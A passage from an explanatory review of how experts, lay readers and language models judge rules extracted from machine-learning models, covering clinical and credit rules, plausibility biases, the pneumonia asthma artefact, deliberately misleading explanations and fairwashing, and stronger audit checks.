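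The rise in F1 from 0.52 to 0.56 therefore combines the effects of dropping rules, rewriting them and retuning their thresholds. Crediting it to the experts would require a comparison with a version in which a program dropped the same number of rules based on accuracy alone and then retuned the rest. The lasso had already raised F1 by the same amount without any expert. Unlike the clinicians in the Boston study, these experts saw the cases while working on the rules, so the final rules are not an independent check on the data. Experts also helped define the events. In roughly a quarter of the Guangzhou events, the records showed no treatment, but experts decided that the patient should have been treated.

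The experts did not see the test results. The system also worked on data from another hospital. The next table compares it with the random forest at two alarm thresholds, using 2,529 events from the Boston database.

| System | Events caught | F1 | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-edited rules | 1,045 | 0.53 | 20 minutes |
| Forest, standard threshold | 851 | 0.46 | 30 minutes |
| Forest, threshold tuned for F1 | 1,109 | 0.48 | 40 minutes |

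The edited rules had the best F1 because over 70% of their alarms were correct. The system raised only about one alarm per patient every 20 hours, but it missed 59% of the events and its warnings came later than the forest's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' cautious rules may have caused the low sensitivity. A ward that already has too many false alarms might accept the missed events and later warnings, but a ward that relied on the system to detect most emergencies could not.

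The edited rules are also long, with 8.9 conditions on average, so the researchers grouped them into nine patterns for display, such as "heart rate rising, blood pressure falling". Nurses see the pattern next to the patient's measurements and can open the full rule.

### When researchers interpret their own rules

Many studies don't consult outside experts. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), the researchers extracted rules from a model of company defaults and interpreted the rules themselves. Their data covered 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms between 2015 and 2024, of which 6,695 defaulted. A gradient-boosting model's accuracy, averaged over defaulting and surviving firms, was 90%.

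Their extraction method, DEXiRE-EVO, evolves short rule lists that predict default if any rule applies and survival otherwise. It starts with 120 candidates, runs for up to 500 generations and favours candidates with high balanced fidelity and inputs that closely match those most important to the model according to CIU, a method for estimating the importance of inputs to individual predictions.

The researchers ran DEXiRE-EVO on three versions of the model: one with company accounts and economic conditions, one without the economic conditions, and one with added information about each firm's past. Average balanced fidelity was between 85.4% and 85.9%, compared with 83.2% for the earlier method DEXiRE. The match with CIU also improved, from 0.44 to between 0.59 and 0.76. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because DEXiRE-EVO selects candidates for their match with CIU.

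From a sample of 21 results, the researchers chose five to interpret. They selected them for high fidelity and a good match with CIU, and preferred those that used the inputs they had already found to be most informative. What they call a rule is usually two or three rules joined by "or". The first of the five predicts default in either of these cases:

- The firm is between 9 and 40 years old, and its accumulated losses exceed 8% of its assets.
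- The firm is at least 9 years old, and its cash flow is at most 2% of its assets.

The conditions on losses and cash flow point in the direction a lender would expect, so they would pass a monotonicity check. The age condition is harder to judge. The researchers explain that unusual accounts are common among very young firms and become a clear sign of trouble only later. That may be true, but if the rules had singled out young firms instead, an economist could just as easily have cited those firms' lack of reserves.

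At least four of the five chosen results never predict default for a firm aged eight or younger, however bad its accounts are. The model itself may rarely predict default for young firms, or it may do so more often and the extracted rules miss those predictions, which is quite possible with a balanced fidelity of about 85%. The researchers could find out which by measuring fidelity separately for young firms, but not by interpreting the rules economically.

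They conclude that the model has identified economically meaningful signs of distress rather than arbitrary correlations. Weak cash flow, high debt and accumulated losses are plausible signs. But the researchers chose the results partly because they used familiar inputs, and they knew what each result predicted before they explained it. A procedure like the Boston study's would be a stricter test. Credit analysts could estimate the risk for the group of firms each of the 21 results describes, without knowing how many had defaulted or which results the researchers preferred.

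## What makes people accept a rule

Readers, like researchers interpreting their own rules, can find a rule convincing for the wrong reasons. Given two rules with the same coverage and precision, a reader may accept one and doubt the other because they differ in length, wording or the familiarity of their terms. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested several such influences in five crowdsourcing experiments, with 2,958 judgements from 390 people.

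### Pairs of rules from four domains

The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how many people die in a country's traffic, how good life is in a city, and whether a film gets good ratings. The researchers formed 158 pairs, most of them with a shorter and a longer rule of similar coverage and precision. One pair was:

- If the mushroom smells of anise, it is edible.
- If the mushroom has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print, it is edible.

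Participants in the United States, Britain and Canada earned seven US cents per judgement. They chose the rule they found more plausible and said whether their preference was strong or weak. They were told they didn't need to check the facts. The researchers chose topics that most people understand but can't judge reliably, and they did not look for mushroom experts or film critics. The results therefore show what sways people who have little relevant knowledge.

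The table gives the correlation (Kendall's τ) between people's preferences and each property of the rules. A positive number means people tended to prefer the rule with more of that property. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.2 means the ordering by preference and the ordering by property agree on 60% of comparisons and disagree on 40%. An asterisk marks correlations statistically significant at the 5% level.

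| Property of the rule | Traffic | Quality of living | Films | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.05 | 0.20* | −0.01 | 0.37* |
| Length, after test questions about "and" | – | −0.03 | – | 0.28* |
| Precision, not shown | – | – | 0.00 | – |
| Precision, shown | – | – | 0.24* | – |
| Coverage, not shown | – | – | −0.07 | – |
| Coverage, shown | – | – | −0.08 | – |
| Relevance of inputs, highest | 0.00 | – | – | 0.27* |
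| Relevance of inputs, average | 0.01 | – | – | −0.11* |
| Relevance of conditions, highest | 0.01 | 0.31* | 0.22* | 0.11* |
| Relevance of conditions, average | 0.04 | 0.29* | 0.15* | −0.19* |
| Familiarity of conditions, highest | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.07 | – |
| Familiarity of conditions, average | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.12 | – |

### Length and the word "and"

In the first experiment, people did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any domain, and they preferred longer ones for mushrooms and quality of living. The mushroom correlation is the strongest in the table but comes from only ten pairs of rules, with 25 judgements each. Fürnkranz and colleagues analysed every judgement as a separate data point, although judgements of the same pair, or by the same person, are likely to be similar. The significance levels therefore overstate the certainty of the results, and ten other pairs of mushroom rules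 might produce a different correlation.

The preference for longer rules resembles the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% of participants chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The longer description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to people judging probability by resemblance, since the longer description sounds more like Linda. Similarly, four matching features may sound more like a real edible mushroom than a smell of anise does.

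The extra detail about Linda is one more thing that has to be true, so it can only lower the probability. By contrast, an extra condition in a rule narrows the group that the prediction is about, which can raise the rule's precision. It can therefore be reasonable to prefer a longer rule, but it is a mistake to believe that it applies to more cases.

Some people may believe this because they misread "and" as "or". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. One rule about traffic predicts a low risk for countries that were both established in 2006 and speak Serbo-Croatian. A reader who misreads the "and" would apply the rule to every country that meets either condition.

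The second experiment repeated the mushroom and quality-of-living comparisons and added test questions in which one of the two rules had conditions that excluded each other. Anyone who understood "and" could see that this rule would never apply. Among people who passed, the preference for longer quality-of-living rules disappeared, but the preference for longer mushroom rules only weakened. Misreading "and" therefore can't fully explain the preference for longer rules.

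The test questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed may have been more careful readers, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining "and" would have changed anyone's mind.

### What people do with precision and coverage

One pair of film rules differed greatly in coverage. The first rule predicts a bad rating for English-language films. It covers 995 films and correctly predicts 518 of them (52%). The second applies only to English-language films released in 2010. It covers 55 films and correctly predicts 29 of them (53%).

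The second rule's precision is less than one percentage point higher and far less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 66%, compared with 49% to 55% for the first rule. Someone who prefers the second rule because 53% is more than 52% shows what psychologists call insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to underestimate how much more reliable a percentage becomes when it is based on many cases.

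In the third experiment, 40 participants saw these figures for each pair of film rules. They tended to prefer the rule with the higher precision, while people who had not seen the figures did not. Coverage had no detectable effect in either group, and Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that people largely ignore it.

The conclusion about coverage is less secure than the one about precision. Adding a condition to a rule often raises its precision and lowers its coverage, so people who prefer high precision will often pick the rule that covers fewer cases. This could hide a weak preference for high coverage. Pairs of rules with equal precision and very different coverage would be a better test.

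When users see only precision, given as a percentage, rules that cover few cases look better than they are.

### Relevant and familiar conditions

In the fourth experiment, participants rated single conditions, such as how strongly an Academy Award or nomination contributes to a good rating. For mushrooms and traffic, they also rated whole inputs, such as cap shape. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared these ratings with the choices from the first experiment.

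In every domain except traffic, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating. The average rating of a rule's conditions predicted their preferences less well, and for mushrooms people even tended to prefer the rule with the lower average. A single convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a rule plausible. Longer rules are more likely to contain one, which may partly explain why people preferred them. The traffic results are weak evidence about inputs, because only six people's ratings remained after the researchers excluded participants who gave very short justifications.

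A single condition may also matter to experts. Kovalerchuk and Fegley point out that the mammography rule the radiologist called risky lacked a condition on irregular shapes that the radiologist's own comparable rule required.

A weak condition might make a rule less convincing. In an experiment on forensic evidence, people who received evidence that weakly supported a suspect's guilt became less convinced of it, which is called the weak evidence effect. If the effect applies to rules, adding "has one ring" to the mushroom rule could make readers doubt that the mushroom is edible, because it seems a poor reason. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test this directly. Their results for films and quality of living fit the idea, since people preferred rules with a higher average relevance, but their results for mushrooms don't.

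The fifth experiment was about familiarity. One rule predicts the highest quality of living for places that are both "European Union member economies" and "imperial free cities". Most readers have heard of the European Union, but many will not know that an imperial free city answered directly to the Holy Roman Emperor. According to the recognition heuristic, people who can't compare two things directly assume that the one they recognise ranks higher. For example, they tend to say that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. A familiar term could make a rule more acceptable in the same way.

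The researchers estimated familiarity with PageRank, a score that is high for Wikipedia articles linked from many other important articles. None of the six correlations was significant, and both film correlations were negative. Either familiarity matters little for such rules, or PageRank is a poor measure of what people recognise.

Conditions can also seem more convincing in combination than individually. In earlier research by Paulheim, many people trusted a rule more when its conditions belonged to the same topic. They would accept that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European Capital of Culture and home to many book publishers, but they found the rule less plausible when it mentioned airlines instead of publishers.

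Different conditions often pick out nearly the same cases. For example, either location or population and area can separate mainland French departments from overseas ones. A rule learner can therefore favor conditions with related meanings, and when Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) changed one to do so, its accuracy hardly fell. Such rules should be more convincing to readers, even though they predict no better than before.

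### Shorter rules are easier to use, not always more convincing

Earlier studies of length seem to contradict one another. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) found that people who worked with larger models gave more wrong answers, took longer and felt less confident. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) timed people on tasks such as classifying a case with a decision tree, and also found that simpler models were easier to interpret.

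Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) got a different result. They showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The students preferred the larger models for a dataset about employment contracts, which they probably knew something about, and the smaller ones for a less familiar dataset about contact lenses. Kononenko (1993) found that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred an explanation that listed how strongly every input counted for or against the diagnosis.

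These studies measured different things. Huysmans and colleagues and Piltaver and colleagues measured performance, which is close to comprehensibility. Allahyari and Lavesson asked for opinions, as did Fürnkranz and colleagues, who asked specifically about plausibility. Both sets of results can be true of the same rules. The mushroom data contain 8,124 mushrooms, and two rules each identify more than 2,000 of them as poisonous without a single mistake:

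- If the mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous.
- If the mushroom has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, it is poisonous.

Anyone can apply the first rule quickly and correctly. The second takes longer and is easier to misapply, but it describes the mushroom more fully, which some readers will find more convincing.

Knowledge of the subject may also determine whether extra conditions help. Allahyari and Lavesson thought their students could make sense of the additional steps for employment contracts but not for contact lenses. This would explain the response of Kononenko's doctors too, but it fits less well with the non-experts who preferred longer rules about mushrooms. Huysmans and colleagues didn't report how much their participants knew about the subject, so their results don't settle the question.

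A short rule can be combined with a fuller description. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) kept their rules for coronary heart disease short and listed "supporting factors" beside them, which are other characteristics that differ clearly between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with this addition, and nobody has to check the supporting factors to apply the rules.

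### Rules that point in the expected direction

The crowdsourcing experiments provide little evidence about the effect of real expertise. Pazzani and colleagues (2001) examined this effect in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, using two medical datasets, on dementia screening and the risk of intellectual disability. They ran a rule learner on each dataset with and without monotonicity constraints, then showed experts the rules and asked how willing they would be to use them in practice.

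Without constraints, a program may produce a rule that predicts dementia partly because the patient answered a memory question correctly. This can happen when only a few patients meet the rule's other conditions and the ones with dementia happened to do well on that question. A constrained program avoids conditions that generally go with the opposite of the outcome the rule predicts.

The experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were also at least as accurate as the others in both datasets. Constraints can improve accuracy by ruling out accidental patterns, but they would reduce it if an input really had an unexpected effect in some group of patients. The study measured only what the experts said they would do, not whether they would follow the rules when treating patients.

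Pazzani's experts said whether they would use a rule, while the clinicians who rated intensive-care rules in the Boston study estimated patients' risk. Their estimates can be checked against the actual death rate. There is no such check on a stated willingness to use a rule, which may reflect the rule's direction, its length or how familiar its terms are.

### Reducing the effect of biases

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) discuss 20 biases that may affect how people interpret rules, and techniques that software designers could use to counter these biases. Most of the evidence comes from general psychology, and they say that studies on machine-learned rules are still needed.

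One way to reduce misreadings of "and" is to write each condition as a full statement. "The country was established in 2006 and its people speak Serbo-Croatian" is harder to misread than a list of two groups. Fürnkranz and colleagues also suggest that a decision tree may help, because its branches show how each condition narrows the group. A short test before the real task, like the one in their second experiment, can identify readers who still misunderstand.

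Because people tend to overlook sample size, a program could show the film rule's precision as "29 of 55 films, probably between 40% and 66%", so that readers always see the uncertainty with the estimate. It could also show how precision changes when each condition is removed, to help readers spot irrelevant conditions that only make a rule sound thorough. Such displays should be tested on the people who will use the rules before anyone assumes they work.

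One way of displaying a rule may not suit every reader. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) examines clinical risk rules extracted from groups of neural networks. It notes that people generally consider such rules explainable because of their logical form, but doctors and patients may not fully understand them. It proposes giving these readers more abstract views and leaving the detailed conditions to the specialists who check the model.

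### Language models as judges

Some researchers now use language models to score rules, because experts have too little time to read thousands of them. *DiSARM* (2026) uses a model to score rules about which products people buy together, from 1 for a rule that common knowledge would immediately suggest to 5 for one that is very hard to anticipate. "People who buy cereal also buy milk" should score low. The aim is to find surprising rules, so a high score is close to the opposite of high plausibility. The scores are useful only if they resemble what the people who will read the rules would find surprising.

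The closest test of whether a language model can replace experts comes from computer security. In *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026), three security experts and a language model compared the same 270 pairs of detection rules, which security software uses to recognise attacks. The experts did not know the model's judgements or which method produced each rule. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

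| Comparison | Same judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 81.1% to 85.2% | 0.685 to 0.751 |
| An expert and the model | 76.7% to 85.9% | 0.609 to 0.745 |

Two of the experts agreed with the model about as much as the experts agreed with each other, and the third agreed with it less. The model could therefore replace an expert almost as well as another expert could. But these rules came from methods for writing detection rules, not from a black-box model, and the judges compared them by set criteria. Judges might agree less if asked a vaguer question about plausibility.

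Results from related tasks are mixed. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), language models made judgements about scientific laws, and five experts then judged samples of the same cases without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between models and experts was again within the range of agreement among the experts.

*HypER* (2025) reports worse results from using GPT-4, a much older model, to judge research hypotheses. GPT-4's clarity ratings correlated moderately with experts' ratings (0.53), but its feasibility ranking had almost no correlation with theirs (−0.08). The researchers suspect that the model scored hypotheses more on fluency than on scientific plausibility. But with only 15 examples, the true correlation for feasibility could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

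A model can also rank explanations much as experts do but use the scale differently. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), language models and crop scientists rated advice for rice farmers over 11 rounds of revision. The two groups' average scores for each round correlated strongly (0.72 to 0.94) but differed by a large and fairly constant amount. A language model could therefore help sort rules for an expert to read, but letting it accept every rule it scores at least 5 out of 7 would be risky, because its 5 doesn't mean the same as an expert's.

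The choice of model also mattered. The crop scientists rated the advice on seven criteria, which gave eight series of scores including the average. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best judge, picked a version within one round of the scientists' favourite in seven of the eight series. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was the worst judge and did so in only one.

Caution is warranted when language models both write rules and review them. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) instructs a model to propose rules for predicting a patient's risk, using standard clinical concepts and round, clinically meaningful thresholds, such as a heart rate of at least 100. It separately instructs a model to act as a clinical expert and assess whether a rule is plausible. Rules written to look familiar to clinicians are likely to pass such a review, whether or not they hold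 for new patients.

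## What agreement with expectation can and cannot show

An expert who approves a rule may mean that the model follows it, that the pattern it describes is real, or that people should act on it. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

| Question about the rule | What answers it directly | What an expert's expectation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe the model? | The model's predictions for real and altered cases | Very little, since knowing medicine or lending doesn't reveal what a model computes |
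| Does it hold in the data? | Its precision on cases that played no part in finding it | Some evidence, mainly when those cases are few |
| Is it a sound guide to action? | Evidence about what happens when people act differently | Often a great deal, because the data may not contain this evidence |

### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, using data on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They wanted to help doctors identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home, so their main measure was the death rate among patients each method predicted would survive. Among the 30% or so of patients that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The methods' error rates were within 1% of one another.

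One of the eight methods learned 738 rules directly from the outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that on one of the project's datasets this method learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

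The rule was still dangerous. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 25% would die at home. Suppose also that 11% of other pneumonia patients die in hospital and 13% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records would correctly predict a lower death rate for patients with asthma. If doctors used its predictions to decide whom to send home, they would choose the patients with asthma, who most need to stay.

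Nothing in Cooper and colleagues' data could have corrected this. Every patient was in hospital, so the data didn't show how anyone would fare at home. The inputs described patients' condition around admission and left out intensive care, so no rule could include the treatment that explained the pattern.

The episode led the researchers to distrust a neural network, although nobody had extracted the rule from it. They reasoned that the network must have learned the same pattern because it was trained on the same data. They could have repaired that fault, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they also receive aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore gave up the network, their most accurate model, in favor of logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. The regression model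 had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

The asthma rule therefore held in the data but was a bad guide to admission decisions. It probably described the network too, but the researchers inferred this without testing it. Whether the rule needs correcting also depends on who uses it. Caruana (2022) considers the same kind of model good for a health insurer but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The rule helps an insurer predict what it wants to know, which is how many patients will die under the usual care.

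Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted their expectations, but other artefacts match them. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the 14,199 patients, it predicted a lower risk for people without a recorded measurement of blood urea. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and the researchers suspect that doctors rarely order the test for patients who seem healthy. A doctor would probably approve the rule "if blood urea is low, predict survival", because high urea is a known danger sign. But part of the pattern comes from doctors' decisions about whom to test, so it could weaken if a hospital started testing everyone.

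### Rules that hide what the model uses

Rules can also meet experts' expectations while misdescribing the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this with 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked the students which of 37 inputs a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most clearly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

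The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants in the test data. They wrote the model as readable rules so that some students could judge it directly. For the other students it remained a black box, and the researchers produced three rule bases that imitated its predictions using different inputs.

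In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the rule bases, together with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four inputs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
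| Rules with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted inputs | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasons the students gave also mostly concerned race and gender. The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but most students whose rules left out race and gender still trusted the model.

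The students' expectations were a good test of the rules they saw. Nearly everyone who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model. The others approved of rules that left out race and gender, but the researchers had asked about the model, which used both.

Fidelity did not reveal the problem, because other inputs carried much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even rules with perfect fidelity can name the wrong input. In their example, a forbidden input and a permitted input always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" if the forbidden input is at least 0, and the rules predict "yes" if the permitted input is at least 0, so the predictions always match.

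They also derive a more general limit. Call rules or models acceptable if they use the inputs that experts want and avoid the ones they forbid. Let

- a be the share of cases on which the best rule base, acceptable or not, disagrees with the model,
- r be the share on which the best acceptable model of any kind disagrees with it, and
- c be the extra disagreement that arises if the rules describing that acceptable model must be acceptable too.

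Some acceptable rule base then disagrees with the original model on at most a + 2r + c of cases. If a and r are 1% and c is 0.5%, an unacceptable model has an acceptable-looking description with at least 96.5% fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their rule bases to mislead. An ordinary extraction method could mislead by accident, for example by producing rules based on income when the model uses postcodes.

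### Choosing the most agreeable rule base

A company that fears an audit has a motive to mislead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show how it could find a rule list that makes an unfair model look fair. Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK.

Disagreement is one minus the fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction, and K is the number of rules. After finding the best list, the program generates many alternatives by banning one of that list's conditions at a time and searching again. The researchers generated 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

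The first model was a random forest that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. Its predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. A program that ranks inputs by influence ranked gender second in the forest and last in the list. For a forest that predicted whether offenders would reoffend, LaundryML cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

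A rule list can have high fidelity to a model and still show a smaller gap in approval rates between groups, because changing a few predictions is enough to shrink the gap. Suppose a model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A rule list that makes the same decisions, except that it refuses 35 of those men and approves 35 more women, has a gap of 6 points but agrees with the model on 96.5% of people.

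Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that an auditor cannot reliably expose such a list by testing it on new people or by waiting until the company updates its model. Explanations that they had adjusted to look fair for one group of people were usually about as faithful, and looked about as fair, for another. One explanation had 95% fidelity to the neural network it imitated and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models trained for the same task.

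Fairwashing works on people who see only the explanation. A simpler defence for an auditor who can query the model is to compute the gap from the model's own predictions.

A fair-looking rule base can describe an unfair model because many different rule bases can describe the same model about equally well. Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) call these rule bases a Rashomon set, which contains every rule base whose error is at most (1 + τ) times that of a good reference rule base. If the reference disagrees with the model on 5% of cases and τ is 0.2, the set includes every rule base that agrees with the model on at least 94% of cases. They suggest computing the range of unfairness within this set. If the range runs from fair to very unfair, one fair-looking rule base shows little about the model. They found a wider range on the income data than on the reoffending data.

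Honest analysts face the same problem when they look for rules that make sense. Suppose ten rule bases are equally faithful and each has a 20% chance of looking convincing to experts. If these chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will look convincing (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Overlap between the rule bases would lower this figure, but an analyst may try far more than ten. In a study of Italian company defaults, for example, the researchers picked five of 21 results partly because those five used familiar inputs. Readers can judge such a choice only if the analyst reports how many rule bases there were and what happened to the others.

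### What approval is worth

How strongly an expert's approval suggests that a rule is sound depends on how often experts approve sound rules compared with artefacts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rules are artefacts, and experts approve 80% of the sound rules and 50% of the artefacts.

| | Sound rules | Artefacts | Total | Share that are artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 50 | 770 | 6.5% |
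| Rejected | 180 | 50 | 230 | 22% |
| All rules | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Approval lowers the chance that a rule is an artefact from 10% to 6.5%, and rejection raises it to 22%. In general, if p is the share of artefacts among all rules, and experts approve a share A of the artefacts and a share S of the sound rules, then the share of artefacts among approved rules is

pA / (pA + (1 − p)S).

If experts approve artefacts and sound rules equally often, artefacts make up the same share of approved rules as of all rules, so approval is no evidence that a rule is sound. If 10% of all rules are artefacts, and experts approve 90% of the artefacts but 80% of the sound rules, artefacts make up 11% of the approved rules. Approval is then slight evidence that a rule is an artefact. This could happen if artefacts contain more of the familiar or detailed conditions that people find convincing.

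Rejection is more informative than approval in the main example, but 78% of the rejected rules are still sound. Deleting them all would remove 180 sound rules and 50 artefacts, and leave another 50 artefacts in place. The 12 rules that the clinicians in Gennatas and colleagues' study disputed most were a similar mixture of artefacts and rules that the clinicians had misjudged, but these 12 can't confirm the calculation because nobody knows how many of the other 114 rules were artefacts.

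A second expert helps if the two make different mistakes. If both approve a rule independently, the chance that it is an artefact falls from 6.5% to 4.2%. If the second expert always agrees with the first, the chance doesn't change. For doctors who trained on the same textbooks, it is probably somewhere in between.

### Should rules have to fit expectations?

In some settings, it makes sense to require that rules agree with domain knowledge. A lender has to justify refusals to applicants, and a rule that rewards extra debt would be hard to defend. It would also give people a reason to borrow more before they apply. In medicine, a wrong rule can harm patients before anyone has collected enough evidence against it.

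The case for using expert knowledge is also strong when samples are small. Suppose 10% of patients die, and an analyst tries 200 rules whose conditions have nothing to do with survival. If each rule covers 20 patients, it has a 12% chance of covering no deaths, so about 24 of the rules will seem to identify perfectly safe groups. Expert knowledge can remove many of these. If each rule covers 200 patients, the chance is less than one in a billion, so expert knowledge is needed much less.

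The objection to this requirement is that it also removes rules that are surprising but true. In Gennatas and colleagues' data, being over 80 did not by itself appear to raise the risk of death in intensive care, which their clinicians had not expected. A hospital that accepted only expected rules would have discarded this finding.

How strictly to require that rules agree with domain knowledge depends on what happens to the rejected ones. A hospital can refuse to act on a surprising rule but keep it for investigation, which protects patients without losing a possible discovery. An auditor should never delete a rule for being surprising, because the surprising behaviour may be what the audit needs to find.

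Removing a rule may also fail to remove the pattern behind it. Caruana and colleagues mention three possible repairs for the neural network:

- Retrain it without any patients who have asthma.
- Remove asthma from the inputs.
- Change the training data to say that patients with asthma died, so that the network treats them as high-risk.

Removing the input might not be enough, because wheezing or chronic lung disease could partly take its place, as other inputs did for race and gender in the bail study. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing the outcomes would confuse receiving intensive care with dying.

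### Checks that do better

Experts' judgements are more informative if they record their expectations before anyone extracts the rules. If they see the rules first, they may find a plausible reason for whatever was extracted. For each input, they can write down whether it should raise or lower the risk, how sure they are, and in which patients they expect exceptions.

Rating rules without seeing the outcomes, as Gennatas and colleagues' clinicians did, serves a similar purpose. A researcher could also randomly reverse some rules' predictions, so that one expert sees "asthma lowers the risk" and another sees "asthma raises the risk". If experts approve both versions equally often, they are responding to something other than their knowledge of asthma. The raters shouldn't know which rules the research team prefers.

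A researcher can measure how often experts approve bad rules, a rate assumed in the approval calculation, by planting artefacts in the data. In a copy of the loan data, the researcher could set the recorded income to 90,000 for many applicants who did not repay, as a faulty data-entry program might. The extraction method may then produce the rule "if income is above 85,000, predict not repay". The researcher mixes rules produced by such artefacts with ordinary ones and counts how many of the planted rules the experts approve. Some planted rules should point in the direction the experts expect, since those are the hardest to notice.

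If experts approve 20 of 40 planted artefacts, their true approval rate for such artefacts is probably between 35% and 65%. With the other figures from the calculation unchanged, between 4.6% and 8.3% of approved rules would then be artefacts. Real artefacts may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so the true share could be higher. Lakkaraju and Bastani used the same principle in their experiment, but planted the fault in a model instead of the data.

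Other checks test the rules without relying on experts. To find out whether the rules describe the model, an auditor can concentrate on the cases where their predictions differ. The test data in the bail study contained about 8,000 defendants, so a fidelity of 98.2% leaves roughly 144 such cases. If the rules classify most of the Black defendants in this group as safe and the model classifies them as risky, the model may well be using race. The auditor can test this by changing only the race in copies of these records and querying the model again. The same test on asthma would have shown whether the pneumonia network had learned the pattern.

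Altered records are essential when two inputs always agree, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, because no real case can separate their effects. A person can also explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treats defendants of different races. When six other law students could do this, only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is much closer to the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing it directly.

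Data from another site can show whether a rule depends on one organisation's habits. Wu and colleagues applied their sepsis rules to 1,468 patients from a second dataset. The rules ranked a patient who died above one who survived 79% of the time, compared with at most 72% for the other methods they tried. However, they recalculated the rules' weights on the second dataset, so the test shows that the conditions were still informative but doesn't show that the original predictions were right. Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*. They applied a model for identifying low-risk pneumonia patients to records from a Boston hospital without recalibrating it.

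Testing a pattern at a new hospital can reveal that it is an artefact of treatment only if that hospital treats patients differently. Caruana and colleagues' readable model found the asthma pattern in data from 78 hospitals in 23 states. The pattern survived because hospitals commonly sent patients with asthma to intensive care, and one more hospital with the same practice would have appeared to confirm it. Similarly, all of Gyimah and colleagues' patients were in hospital, so their test can't show who would be safe at home.

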